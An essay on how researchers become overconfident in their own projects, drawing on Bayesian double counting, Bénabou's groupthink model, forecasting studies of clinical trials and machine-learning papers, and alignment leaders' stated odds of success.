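Suppose Dana works with Eli, Farah and Gus, and all four give the lie detector a 20% chance of working. They then see one encouraging test result, which is three times as likely if the method is sound as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a 43% chance, and each of them privately works this out. Over lunch they learn that everyone has become more hopeful. If each treats the confidence of the other three as three more pieces of evidence, all as strong as the test, the odds rise to 81:4, a 95% chance, even though they have run only one test.

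The 95% would have been correct if all four had run separate tests and got the same result. So each of them needs to know why the others are confident, which they can't learn from "I'm feeling good about this." Kahneman had his textbook team write down their estimates privately, which stops people from copying each other. But four private estimates based on the same test provide only as much evidence as that one test.

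This error can also make a group too pessimistic. One failed test of the same strength should lower the estimate from 20% to about 8%, but if the four counted it four times, they would end up at 0.3%. Pessimists who have all read the same persuasive essay could make each other too pessimistic in the same way.

The group may also underestimate how many of its members have doubts, because people keep them quiet. An editor of AI safety research once did a two-week trial at a prominent effective altruism organization and didn't get the job. He later learned that someone there had called him "a bit of a downer", although colleagues elsewhere found him oddly cheerful. He concluded that the movement's professional culture favors people who never call a problem insurmountable, partly because that attitude helps with ambitious projects. That impression of him may not have been why he was rejected,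 since his would-be manager also thought he was learning a technical framework too slowly. One reader agreed that he had noticed something real, but added that people in the movement are unusually pessimistic about some things. His story illustrates how a newcomer might learn to keep doubts private, and how colleagues could then mistake the silence for agreement, but one case can't show how common the problem is.

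### How denial spreads

A team can become overoptimistic by double counting evidence, but *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) showed that this can also happen when its members learn nothing from each other. Everyone in Bénabou's model sees the same news about a joint project, so nobody has any reason to treat a colleague's opinion as evidence. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term "groupthink" with a 1972 book on policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

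The news is either good or bad. Members who receive bad news can accept it, or they can explain it away or forget it, perhaps without realizing. They then decide whether to keep working on the project. Those who accept the bad news stop, and those who deny it carry on. While they wait for the outcome, they enjoy or dread what they expect, much as people do in Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Finally, each member receives:

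result = *θ* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others]

Here *θ* is the value of the project, and *α* is the share of a member's result that depends on her own effort. A negative *θ* means that carrying on does harm, for instance because a company comes to rely on a lie detector that doesn't work.

Suppose *θ* is 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and the news is good 80% of the time. Effort subtracts 1 unit from the payoff, *α* is 0.2, and feelings count for a quarter as much as results. The table shows Dana's position after bad news.

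| Teammates | Dana | Result minus effort | Feelings while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the news | Accepts it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the news | Denies it | −3 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Deny the news | Accepts it | −8 | −2 | −10 |
| Deny the news | Denies it | −11 | +1.5 | −9.5 |

Dana always loses 3 units by denying the news, 1 from the effort and 2 from the harm it does her. Among realists, denial improves her feelings by only 2.5, so she does better to accept the news. Among deniers, accepting the news means dreading the harm her colleagues are about to do, so denial improves her feelings by 3.5, more than the 3 she loses. (Her hopes in the last row are worth 1.5 rather than 2.5 because people who habitually deny bad news can't fully trust their memory of good news.) The same team could therefore settle into shared realism or shared denial, and either would last. Bénabou calls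 this mutually assured delusion.

Denial spreads through a team when it harms the other members. The effect reverses if carrying on is still worthwhile after bad news, because denial then helps them. Suppose *θ* is +2 after the bad news. If Dana's colleagues ignore the news and keep working, she expects 1.6 units instead of nothing. This makes the news easier to bear, so she has less reason to deny it.

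Bénabou also separates groupthink from useful morale this way. When *θ* is +2, Dana loses 1 unit by working and gets back only 0.4, but her colleagues gain another 1.6. If everyone were realistic, they would all stop working and the team would be worse off. Shared denial keeps them working and leaves each member 0.3 units better off, averaged over good and bad news. When *θ* is −10, shared denial leaves each member 2.7 units worse off. Part of that loss comes in good times, because members of a team that denies bad news can't be sure that good news is real.

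A little blind persistence in a failing research program may do no harm if the program still trains people and produces useful tools. The same persistence could do great harm if an AI company is releasing more powerful systems because it believes the program is working. Bénabou observes that can-do optimism can help at the start of a venture and become dangerous once the organization takes on higher-stakes projects.

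Bénabou expects shared denial to be most common among people who depend heavily on each other's judgment and can't easily leave, for instance because of specialized skills or a professional reputation tied to the project. He also sees a risk of it with new, complex technologies that usually pay off but have a small chance of disaster. His examples come mostly from finance, but a small organization with a single research program fits the first description well. Very bad news can lead a loosely connected group to face the truth, but it can make the truth even harder to face in a tightly connected group like this.

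Leaders have the most influence. In the model, staff tend to adopt the leader's attitude to bad news, whether realism or denial, because they can lose their jobs if a manager is deluded, while the manager loses little if one employee works too hard on a bad project. Recruitment can strengthen this effect. Bénabou notes that in a 2005 model by Van den Steen, managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. This adds to the selection through hiring described earlier, and each recruit who joined because of the vision adds another confident opinion for colleagues to count.

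The model also explains why groups treat dissenters inconsistently. When harm is possible, members would agree in advance to protect anyone who brings bad news, because denial is less rewarding when the news is likely to be raised again. But after they have done the work and can only wait, hearing the news makes them miserable, and they may all prefer to silence whoever brings it. Bénabou therefore recommends setting up protections early, such as devil's advocates and rules that shield whistle-blowers. A research team could decide before its first experiment who will review the failures and what result would count against the program.

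Bénabou said that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market. He relied on case studies and official inquiries, including the one into NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Some of the best field evidence he cites comes from the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers who worked in mortgage securitization were more likely than real estate lawyers or analysts of companies in other industries to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell when prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what their firms were telling customers. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take those jobs, so the comparison can't show that the managers got their optimism from colleagues.

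In the working-paper version, Bénabou says that the model also accounts for fatalism and collective resignation. A group convinced that alignment is hopeless could become as resistant to good news as an optimistic group is to bad news.

### Experiments on confidence in groups

*The social transmission of overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and Tenney, 2021) reports six studies of whether people pick up overconfidence from each other. Strangers who worked together in randomly chosen pairs became more like their partners in how much they overrated their own rank. In a controlled experiment, seeing overconfident peers made people more overconfident. The effect carried over to other tasks and was still there days later.

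According to The Psychologist, students copied the overconfidence of partners who supposedly attended their own university, but not that of people from a rival university's sports team. If researchers behave similarly, members of each program could grow more confident by talking to each other while discounting equally confident people in other programs. However, the studies measured whether people ranked themselves too highly against others. They did not test whether people overestimate their absolute performance, which is closer to overestimating a program's chance of success.

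Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, come closer to testing what happens when people take each other's confidence as evidence. Participants took an IQ test and estimated how well they had done compared with others. Partway through, each could see the changing estimates of someone who had performed similarly. Participants gave much more weight to each other's beliefs when those beliefs were welcome, which made their initial bias much worse. Objective public information did not have this effect. Double counting alone should strengthen unwelcome beliefs as much as welcome ones, so the uneven response suggests that participants were also believing what they wanted to believe.

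How a team describes its leader may matter too. In the experiments in *Strength of Weak Leaders*, some teams learned that their leader had stood out in past performance or in confidence. These teams gave the leader's opinion more weight, which left them vulnerable to the leader's mistakes. Teams with randomly chosen leaders weighed opinions more equally and performed better. Overconfidence by either the leader or the other members, measured by how narrow a range they gave around their estimates, also lowered performance.

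Overconfidence can look much better when a task rewards effort than when it rewards accurate judgment, as these tasks did. In *The role of self-confidence in teamwork* (Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto, 2024), 240 participants took a general knowledge quiz in groups of twelve. An easy quiz led people to overestimate their rank by 1.2 places on average, and a hard one led them to underestimate it by about half a place. Participants then worked in pairs, clicking to move a tray and catch falling balls on a screen. Each click cost money, each catch earned more if the person making it had a higher quiz rank, and the pair split the revenue equally.

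People who had taken the easy quiz put in 21.1% more effort. Team revenue rose with overconfidence, so overconfidence partly solved the problem that team members are tempted to let others do the work. The economists Gervais and Goldstein had predicted this in a 2007 model. They had also predicted that people would work harder if they knew their partner was overconfident, but Bruhin and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants could see both their partner's true ability and the partner's belief about it, which may be why the belief didn't make them work harder. A moderately overconfident person could gain, but a very overconfident one wasted effort while the partner collected half the proceeds.

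More catches always brought in more revenue in this experiment, so it resembles Bénabou's case of useful morale. Participants could not put their effort into the wrong task, whereas researchers can spend years on the wrong problem.

### Confidence as a substitute for willpower

Confidence can also help someone who works alone. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole studied people who give the present too much weight and so put off work they had sincerely planned to do.

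Suppose Dana values success with the lie detector at 100 units and avoiding the work at 20, and she gives anything in the future half the weight of anything today. When she plans next month's work, the effort and the reward are both in the future, so she wants to do it if the chance of success is above 20%. When the day comes, only the effort is immediate, and she will do the work only if she thinks the chance is above 40%. If the true chance is 30% and she knows it, she will plan to work and then put it off. If she believes it is 45%, she will do the work, as she had wanted. But if the true chance is 10%, the same belief will keep her working on something she should have dropped.

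Whether positive thinking helps depends on the task and the person. Bénabou and Tirole find that it can help when the work is very hard and willpower is weak, but that people with reasonable self-control do better to be honest with themselves when the work is moderately difficult. People may deceive themselves even when honesty would serve them better. Pessimism can also motivate people. If a better chance of success would tempt someone to make less effort, she may play down her chances, like a student who attributes good grades to luck.

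Anyone who benefits from Dana's work has a similar reason to raise her confidence. Her manager may praise a mediocre result because a discouraged Dana would get less done. Dana can also do much to raise her own confidence. Bénabou and Tirole describe a researcher who responds to a critical referee by looking for reasons to think the referee has poor taste or a stake in a rival theory. They also quote Charles Darwin, who wrote down any fact that went against his conclusions as soon as he came across it, because he had found he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones.

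The benefit in this model comes from getting the work done, and a false belief is only one way to do that. Dana could also agree on deadlines with a colleague, or accept a salary that depends on finishing each stage. Leaders can also motivate people without misleading them. Bénabou describes a 1998 model by Hermalin in which a leader who knows that effort will be worthwhile works especially hard to show it, and everyone else works harder as a result. Even if Dana does need to believe the chance is 45% in order to work, a funder deciding how to divide its money needs to know that it is 30%.

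### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman made a bolder case for optimism in 1967. He had studied eleven development projects, including a paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. The mill depended on local bamboo, which unexpectedly flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began looking for other plants to use. Hirschman thought they would never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble, which would have been a pity because they had also failed to foresee their own resourcefulness. He called this the principle of the hiding hand. Because people don't see the difficulties ahead, they start projects that they turn out to be able to complete.

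The argument holds only if people underestimate both the difficulties and their ability to deal with them, by roughly the same amount. If they underestimate only the difficulties, optimism just leads them into bad projects.

In a 2016 paper, Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein compared forecasts with outcomes for a much larger set of projects than Hirschman had. They found that his pattern, in which unexpectedly high benefits make up for unexpectedly high costs, was rare. More often, planners had been too optimistic about both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein called the force behind this a malevolent hiding hand and saw it as the planning fallacy on a very large scale.

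Hirschman's argument might hold up better for research than for construction. A failed attempt at a lie detector could teach the field something useful about how models represent truth, and a comparison with the original forecast could miss that benefit because nobody had forecast it. But funders who know this can back a program with a 10% chance of reaching its goal because the by-products would be valuable, so nobody needs to tell them that the chance is 50%.

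### Pursuing a program without believing in it

A field may need people to work on programs that will probably fail. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists can do better as a community by dividing themselves between methods than by all choosing the most promising one.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance at least one succeeds |
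|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 58% | 16% | 65% |

The last two people on A add only 2 percentage points to its chances of success, so they are more useful on B. If they moved, either of them could say that B will probably fail, that A is far more promising, and that B is still the right place for them to work.

They might even choose B out of ambition. If the members of a successful program are equally likely to get the credit, each of the eight on A has about a 7% chance of it and each of the two on B has 8%. Kitcher pointed out that a desire for credit can spread scientists across programs in this way. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science allocates people between programs better because it gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Neither argument requires anybody to overestimate their chances.

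Kevin Zollman's work is more favorable to stubborn beliefs. In a 2010 paper he modeled scientists who choose between two methods, see how well they work, and share their results. If they share everything and update quickly, a run of bad luck can make all of them abandon the better method, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. Zollman found that a field can avoid this if scientists hear about only some of each other's results, or if they start with extreme beliefs that take a lot of evidence to change. Overconfidence would then protect good programs from early disappointments. But if scientists are both stubborn and poorly informed about each other's work, they may never agree on the better method, so their confidence has to yield to evidence eventually.

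Funders could provide the same protection by paying two people to stay on B for five years, whatever the early results. They would need honest estimates to do this well. If the researchers on B put their chance of success at 60%, as those on A do, a funder might move half the field to B and make A much less likely to succeed.

The attitude Will Fleisher calls endorsement could make this honesty easier. He argues that researchers can endorse a theory, committing themselves to developing and defending it, without believing that it is likely to be true. This can be rational because it helps inquiry as a whole. Fleisher also argues that when researchers assert their theories in the course of research, they are often expressing endorsement rather than belief. On this view, Dana could argue hard for her detector at a conference and privately give it a 16% chance without being insincere.

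Expressed confidence and private belief may be difficult to keep apart for long. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1981 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which people who had to present themselves favorably later reported higher self-esteem, while those who had to criticize themselves reported lower. Someone who spends years pitching a program might likewise come to believe the pitch. But most of the students in Arkes and Blumer's experiment were willing to finish the plane even though the typical estimate of its chance of success was well below 50%. People can evidently pursue a project without believing it will work, at least in a short exercise with nothing at stake.

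Listeners also have to distinguish belief from endorsement. "We're going to solve this" could express either, and colleagues at a conference may know which is meant. A funder who asks for a probability is asking what Dana believes, so she can't defend an inflated figure by saying she only meant to endorse the program. She could put 16% on the grant form and save the advocacy for her talks, but the people she is trying to recruit may hear only the talks.

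## How accurately researchers forecast their own projects

People who run clinical trials or submit papers to conferences learn within months or a few years whether they succeeded, so outsiders can check their forecasts, though few have. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) knew of only two earlier studies that had directly tested investigators' judgments about trials, and neither had focused on the principal investigators, who lead the trials.

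### Investigators and their own trials

Between 2013 and 2017, Benjamin and colleagues emailed the principal investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 of them (16.7%) sent back forecasts. Each estimated the probability that the main result would be statistically significant in favor of the new treatment, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would close by the date in its first registration. By June 2019, the team knew the main result of 104 trials, the recruitment of 281, and whether 536 had closed on time.

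| | Main result | Recruitment | Closing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Actual success rate | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score from always giving the historical rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Discrimination | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect forecasts would score 1.

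On the main result, the investigators' Brier score was no better than they would have got by always answering 50%. The discrimination of 0.76 shows that they had some idea which trials would succeed, but their optimism canceled out the value of that knowledge. Subtracting the average overestimate of 16 points from every forecast would have improved the score to about 0.22, although nobody could have known the right amount to subtract in advance. The investigators knew very little about which trials would finish late, so the same correction would have brought their recruitment forecasts only to about 0.25, roughly the historical rate's score, and their forecasts of closing on time to 0.17, still worse than the historical rate.

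More than half of the investigators also gave their recruitment target at least a 90% chance of being met, and 22% were that confident about the main result. Benjamin and colleagues point out that such confidence in a result is hard to justify even for someone who fully believes in the treatment. Researchers commonly plan a trial to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the treatment works as well as they assumed. A forecast of 95% makes sense only if the investigator expects the treatment to work better than the trial's design assumed.

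About 6% of investigators gave their trial a 10% or lower chance of recruiting its patients. Those this pessimistic about recruitment or timing made more accurate forecasts than people with moderate views, and the most confident made less accurate ones. Benjamin and colleagues doubted that investigators should start trials they believe will almost certainly fail to recruit their patients.

The investigators may have expressed more optimism than they felt. They had no financial reason to be accurate and may have wanted to appear confident in their own trials. Nearly all the forecasts were multiples of five, which suggests they answered quickly. Forecasts for the main result also included a cluster at exactly 50%, perhaps from investigators who thought they should be undecided when starting a trial.

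The sample of trials is another problem. Benjamin and colleagues stopped collecting data once they had about 100 main results, so they missed trials that took longer to report. Forecasts of recruitment and timing were somewhat more accurate for the trials where they knew all three outcomes, so trials that report early may run more smoothly. The historical rate for closing on time, 27.3%, has a similar flaw because it covers only trials that had already listed an actual completion date and leaves out those that were late and still running.

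### Authors and their own papers

AI researchers are also poor at forecasting whether a conference will accept their papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, surveyed authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Although the survey question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%, the median author gave their own paper a 70% chance of acceptance. The conference accepted 25.8% of submissions that year.

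Giving every paper a 25% chance of acceptance would have produced a Brier score of about 0.19 (lower is better). Authors invited to review for the conference scored 0.36, and the more senior authors invited to oversee the reviewing scored 0.33. Authors outside both groups did worse. Experience may have helped a little, but senior authors may also have had more papers accepted, which would improve any optimistic forecaster's score.

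Authors who gave low odds were much more accurate. For forecasts up to 35%, the share of papers accepted was close to the forecast. Above 35%, forecasts had no relation to the acceptance rate, so papers given a 90% chance did no better than papers given 50%. Fewer than 15% of answers were below 40%, so the good calibration applies to a small minority. It was also fairly easy to achieve, because forecasts of 20% or 30% were close to the acceptance rate given in the question. An alignment researcher's forecast of 25% can't be assumed to be as accurate just because it sounds modest, since it would be far too high if only one agenda in a hundred succeeds.

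Reviewers are inconsistent, which should have made the authors more cautious. The conference sent 10% of the papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If each committee accepted about a quarter of its papers, even an author who knew that one had accepted her paper should have given it only about a 55% chance with the other. The median author estimated a 70% chance of acceptance without knowing either committee's decision.

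The authors may not have been entirely honest. Rastogi and colleagues promised that reviewers and co-authors would not see the answers, but an author who feared a leak would have had a reason to exaggerate. The survey also received only 26.7% of the possible answers. Non-response can't easily explain the whole result, however, because even if the missing answers had averaged 25.8%, the overall average would still have been about 37%.

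After the first reviews arrived, the authors said whether the reviews had changed their view of the paper's scientific value, and about half of the answers reported a change. Even for papers that the conference later rejected, more than 30% reported a more positive view. This resembles the uneven learning from good and bad news in Sharot's experiments, since the reviews must often have disappointed people who had expected acceptance, but a reviewer can also praise a contribution that the author had undervalued and still recommend rejection. The question was about value, so the answers don't show whether the authors lowered their estimated odds of acceptance. The response rate was only 12.3%, and about 40% of the answers were for accepted papers, which suggests that authors with bad reviews were more likely to withdraw or not respond.

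### Ranking one's own work

Researchers seem to be better at ranking their own projects than at estimating any one project's odds of success. Someone who overrates all her papers by the same amount will still rank them correctly. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on a similar survey, makes much the same point about reviewers, whose harshness or generosity has little effect on their rankings.

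At ICML 2023, a large machine-learning conference, Su, Collina and colleagues had 1,342 researchers rank their own submissions by quality. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compares those rankings with citations over the next 16 months. The papers that authors ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. The difference was about as large among rejected papers. Reviewers' scores predicted citations less well than the authors' rankings did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author, though 5 were ranked last by at least one.

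Part of the difference may come from authors promoting the papers they like best. Su and colleagues allowed for self-citations and for how early a paper had appeared online, but an author can also draw attention to a favorite paper in talks and conversations. The rankings predicted reviewers' opinions less well than they predicted citations. According to *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), before authors replied to the reviewers, 42.2% of them had a lowest-ranked paper that scored at least as high as their top-ranked one.

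When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. Co-authors disagreed about how to rank their joint papers almost as often (32%). Rastogi and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to rank papers objectively, in which case some of these errors have little to do with bias.

If Dana's judgment is like that of these authors, her pick of the most promising of her three ideas is more reliable than her estimate of its chance of success. Her pick would help a funder who had already decided to back her, but not one choosing between her and another team.

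### When an assumed effect is not a belief

Investigators also make a forecast when they calculate how many patients a trial needs, because they have to assume how well the treatment will work. Researchers have compared these assumptions with the results of far more trials than Benjamin's survey covered.

Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2011), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, examined 359 large American cancer trials with about 150,000 patients. The treatment did as well as the researchers had expected in only 17% of the trials. The median ratio of expected to observed effects was 1.34 in conclusive trials and 1.86 in inconclusive ones. For example, if researchers expected patients on the old treatment to die at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the new one, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that they actually died at 1.12 times the rate.

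Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that optimism bias contributes to inconclusive trials. That seems right, since researchers who expect a large effect will recruit too few patients to detect a small one. But the ratio of expected to observed effect would be higher in inconclusive trials even if researchers were equally optimistic in all trials, because a trial is more likely to be inconclusive when the observed effect happens to be small.

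*The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers, 2025), a Dutch study, looked at 50 trials that one ethics committee had approved between 2015 and 2018. The assumed effect was larger than the observed one in 40 of them (80%), while random errors alone would have produced about 25 overestimates. The median assumed effect was 0.60 standard deviations, and the median observed effect was 0.43. The study probably missed some of the worst overestimates, because trials with disappointing results take longer to publish. It cites earlier studies in which the share of overestimates was 82%, 83% and 90%. The 90% figure comes from *'Optimism bias' in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials*, which covered American cancer trials published between 2007 and 2017.

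These assumptions may overstate how optimistic the investigators are. Benjamin and colleagues note that an investigator who knows she can't find enough patients to detect a small effect may assume a large one so that a small trial looks adequate.

Suppose a hospital can recruit 90 patients for a two-group trial, and the investigator privately expects an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. She would need about 350 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If she assumes an effect of 0.6 instead, she needs only about 90 and can go ahead. Her protocol then implies an 80% chance of success if the assumed effect is right, while her private expectation implies about 30%. She has no false belief about the treatment, but the people who approve and fund the trial may form one. The study manager in White and Hind's interviews described a similar habit of working backward.

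The forecasts that Benjamin and colleagues collected suggest that investigators fairly often doubt the power calculations in their own protocols. An investigator who believed the calculation would usually put the chance of a significant result at 80% or more, but the average forecast was 60%. This evidence is weak, because many of the trials were small, early studies that may not have had a power calculation. Even when asked directly, the investigators were too optimistic, since only 43% of the trials succeeded.

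The source of the assumed effect also seems to matter. Jansen and colleagues found little or no overestimation in trials that based the effect on a pilot study, and a lot in trials that relied on expert opinion or a conventional figure. Company-sponsored trials had less overestimation than investigator-initiated ones. These groups are small and they overlap, since companies are probably more likely to run pilot studies. In 23 of the 50 protocols, the investigators didn't explain where the assumed effect came from, and the committee asked for a justification in only three cases.

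### Why a true hypothesis can still fail

Researchers can be right about a hypothesis and still greatly overestimate the chance that their experiment testing it will succeed. In *The Psychology of Scientific Overconfidence*, a talk at a conference on the study of science, Kahneman (2019) said there is evidence of "massive miscalibration" in the chances of success that investigators give their experiments. He was speaking mainly of psychology and proposed three causes.

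One reason researchers may overestimate the effects they study is that they see both versions of the experiment, while in many designs each participant sees only one. Suppose a psychologist tests whether people trust a warning more when it comes from a doctor than from a company. Reading the two warnings side by side, she finds the difference obvious. Her participants can't compare the warnings, and these people vary in how trusting they are, how carefully they read and what mood they are in.

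A researcher may overestimate her chance of a significant result because her hypothesis is almost certainly right about the direction of an effect, even though the effect is probably weak. Another cause is poor intuition about the size of effects, which Kahneman calls "noise-neglect". Suppose a doctor's warning raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations. With 50 people in each group, the chance of a significant result is only 17%, and she would need almost 400 in each group to raise it to 80%. Someone who thinks "this is surely true" can easily estimate 80% when the right answer is 17%.

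Kahneman adds that such researchers will resist a negative result. In this example, the psychologist would be right to keep believing that doctors inspire more trust, because a study of that size usually misses the effect, but for the same reason she would be wrong to think she had just been unlucky. This explanation does not depend on her wanting the hypothesis to be true, and an outsider who saw both warnings side by side could make the same mistake.

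Something similar could affect Dana's lie detector. She knows which of the model's statements are planted lies, so the difference between them and its honest statements may seem clearer to her than it is in the model's internal activity. That activity could contain a real signal of lying that is too weak for a detector to catch nine lies in ten.

### Forecasts of other people's projects

In at least one study, cancer experts' forecasts of clinical trial outcomes were inaccurate and, if anything, too pessimistic. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman and his colleagues asked the experts about more than a dozen trials, according to McGill University's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018), which summarizes a STAT News article about the research.

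These were mostly other people's trials. In The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, Kimmelman describes what seems to be the same research. His team asked a panel of specialists in three kinds of cancer to forecast trials that were under way. The specialists gave the trials a 34% chance of success on average, and 40% succeeded. There were about fifteen trials, so one fewer success would have removed the difference. Although the specialists weren't optimistic overall, their forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% every time. Kimmelman also mentions a study, then unpublished, in which oncologists forecast surprisingly well.

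A panel's caution about other people's trials fits the idea that people become too optimistic because they chose a project or want it to succeed. But researchers can also be too optimistic about work that isn't theirs. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes a survey about attempts to repeat five published laboratory studies. None of the attempts succeeded. Excluding answers of exactly 50%, only 20% of the forecasts about statistical significance put the chance of success below 50%. Five studies is a very small sample, and even moderate expectations would have looked too hopeful after five failures. Still, the forecasters had little personal stake in most of these studies, so their optimism probably came from trusting published research too much.

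The most direct comparison between insiders and outsiders found them about equally accurate. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020) asked 71 neurology experts, some of them co-investigators and others independent, to forecast the outcomes of three trials. Benjamin and colleagues add that the co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments. This counts against the idea that having a stake in a project is the main cause of inaccurate forecasts. However, there were only three trials, and a co-investigator usually has less at stake in a trial than the person who designed it.

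Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) reviewed five studies of this kind in *Predicting clinical trial results*. They concluded that individual experts are often uninformative about trials, but that their forecasts often contain some signal about which trials will be positive, especially when combined.

There is less evidence about AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that an AI system beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. The researchers could not rule out that the system relied on misleading cues, and the experts weren't judging their own projects. If the result holds up, experts overlook some of the available evidence even when judging ideas they have no reason to favor.

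*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could take an unpublished research question and produce a paper that would pass review by the people who had originally worked on the question. Before running the study, twelve of its authors estimated the chance that the agent would succeed. Seven said 30% or less, four said between 40% and 60%, and one said 95%. The original researchers rejected both of the agent's papers.

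Two papers are too few to test these forecasts, but most of them were much lower than the 70% that NeurIPS authors typically gave their own submissions. The study's authors may have been less optimistic because they had less to gain from the agent's success. Their study would be just as publishable if the agent failed, whereas someone forecasting how well her own method will work has a stake in its success.

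### From trials and papers to agendas

These studies show that researchers tend to overestimate their own projects, but don't identify the cause. The investigators in Benjamin's survey had chosen their trials, wanted them to succeed and had planned them in detail, so selection, motivation and the planning fallacy would all raise their forecasts. The survey took place after they had registered the trials, so it didn't record what they expected when they were still choosing. Separating the causes would require forecasts of the same projects from the people who chose them, people who considered and declined them, and outsiders with no stake.

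The average overestimate was 16 points for the main result, 36 for recruitment and 59 for closing on time. This pattern suggests that the main problem was planning rather than faith in the treatment, which should have inflated forecasts of the main result the most. But each figure comes from a different number of trials, and the 59 points may partly reflect a strict definition, since a trial that closed one day late counted as a failure. Investigators may also have registered dates that they thought a funder wanted to see.

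Forecasts for long research agendas could be better or worse than those for trials and papers. A conference paper succeeds or fails within four months, by known rules, and its author has usually been through the process before. Most trials have a registered target and a date. Alignment researchers have no comparable target, date or experience for the goal of aligning superhuman systems, and may not learn the outcome for a decade or more. If people with clear goals and frequent feedback put their chances at 70% when about 26% succeed, there is little reason to expect alignment researchers to do better. On the other hand, someone deciding how to spend ten years of her career might think harder about her odds than an author who loses almost nothing by being wrong about a paper, although investigators also have a lot at stake in their trials.

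The average forecast was 1.4 times the success rate for the main result of a trial, 5.4 times for closing a trial on time and 2.6 times for a conference paper. These ratios don't reliably apply to Dana's detector, because none of them comes from projects like hers. If she gives it a 25% chance of working on superhuman models, dividing by the ratios gives anything from 5% to 18%. The low response rates add to the uncertainty, because the investigators who ignored the email could have been more realistic than those who answered, or too busy with a trial that was already running late.

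Researchers with a very ambitious goal may also be more overoptimistic than these figures suggest. About four in ten of the trials produced the result the investigators wanted, so even an investigator certain of success could overstate the chance by a factor of only about two and a half. When the true chance is 1%, a researcher who puts it at 10% has overstated it tenfold but can still sound cautious.

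## Odds stated by alignment leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2023, Jan Leike was leading OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. When Daniel Filan asked him in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* why he was so optimistic about the team's plan, Leike gave an 85% chance that some version of it would succeed at aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% the year before.

Filan had just mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the plan a 15% chance. Leike pointed out that the market was about whether the team would succeed within four years, which could be a much harder question.

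### Why 85% and 15% can both be right

Someone who was hopeful about the approach but doubtful about the date could give the plan an 85% chance of working eventually and a 15% chance of working by mid-2027. Those figures imply that, if the plan works, it has about an 18% chance of doing so by mid-2027. Leike didn't give his own odds of success within four years, so we can't tell how far he disagreed with the market. But he said the team had wanted a goal that felt achievable, which suggests his odds would have been above 15%.

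"Some version" of the plan could also differ greatly from the original, and another company could carry it out, so the 85% applies more to the approach than to the team. The market's question was narrower, and the team could miss the deadline for a harmless reason. Leike said that if AI progress slowed, there might be no model capable of useful alignment research by 2027. The project would then take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

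Even without a deadline, 85% is a lot to give one approach. It leaves 15% for failure and every other route to a solution combined. The plan's two main steps are building a trustworthy automated alignment researcher and using it to align superintelligence. If both steps are equally likely to succeed, each needs about a 92% chance for the plan to reach 85%.

### Leike's five reasons

Leike gave Filan five reasons for his optimism:

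- The evidence had been better than he expected. Language models already knew a lot about what people value, and training them on human ratings of their answers had worked surprisingly well. On tasks from paying customers, people preferred an early OpenAI model trained this way to an ordinary one 100 times larger.
- Researchers could measure progress on many parts of the problem, so they could try things and improve them.
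- The team only had to align a system about as capable as a human researcher, which could then help with the rest.
- Judging research is easier than doing it, much as choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one.
- Language models were going to get very good, and most alignment research consists of tasks that start and end with text.

Only the first reason is mainly a report of new evidence. The third is that the target is lower, at least for the part of the work that people have to do themselves. Leike said that he once had no idea how to align superintelligence, and that the job looked a lot easier once he realized he could aim for an automated researcher first.

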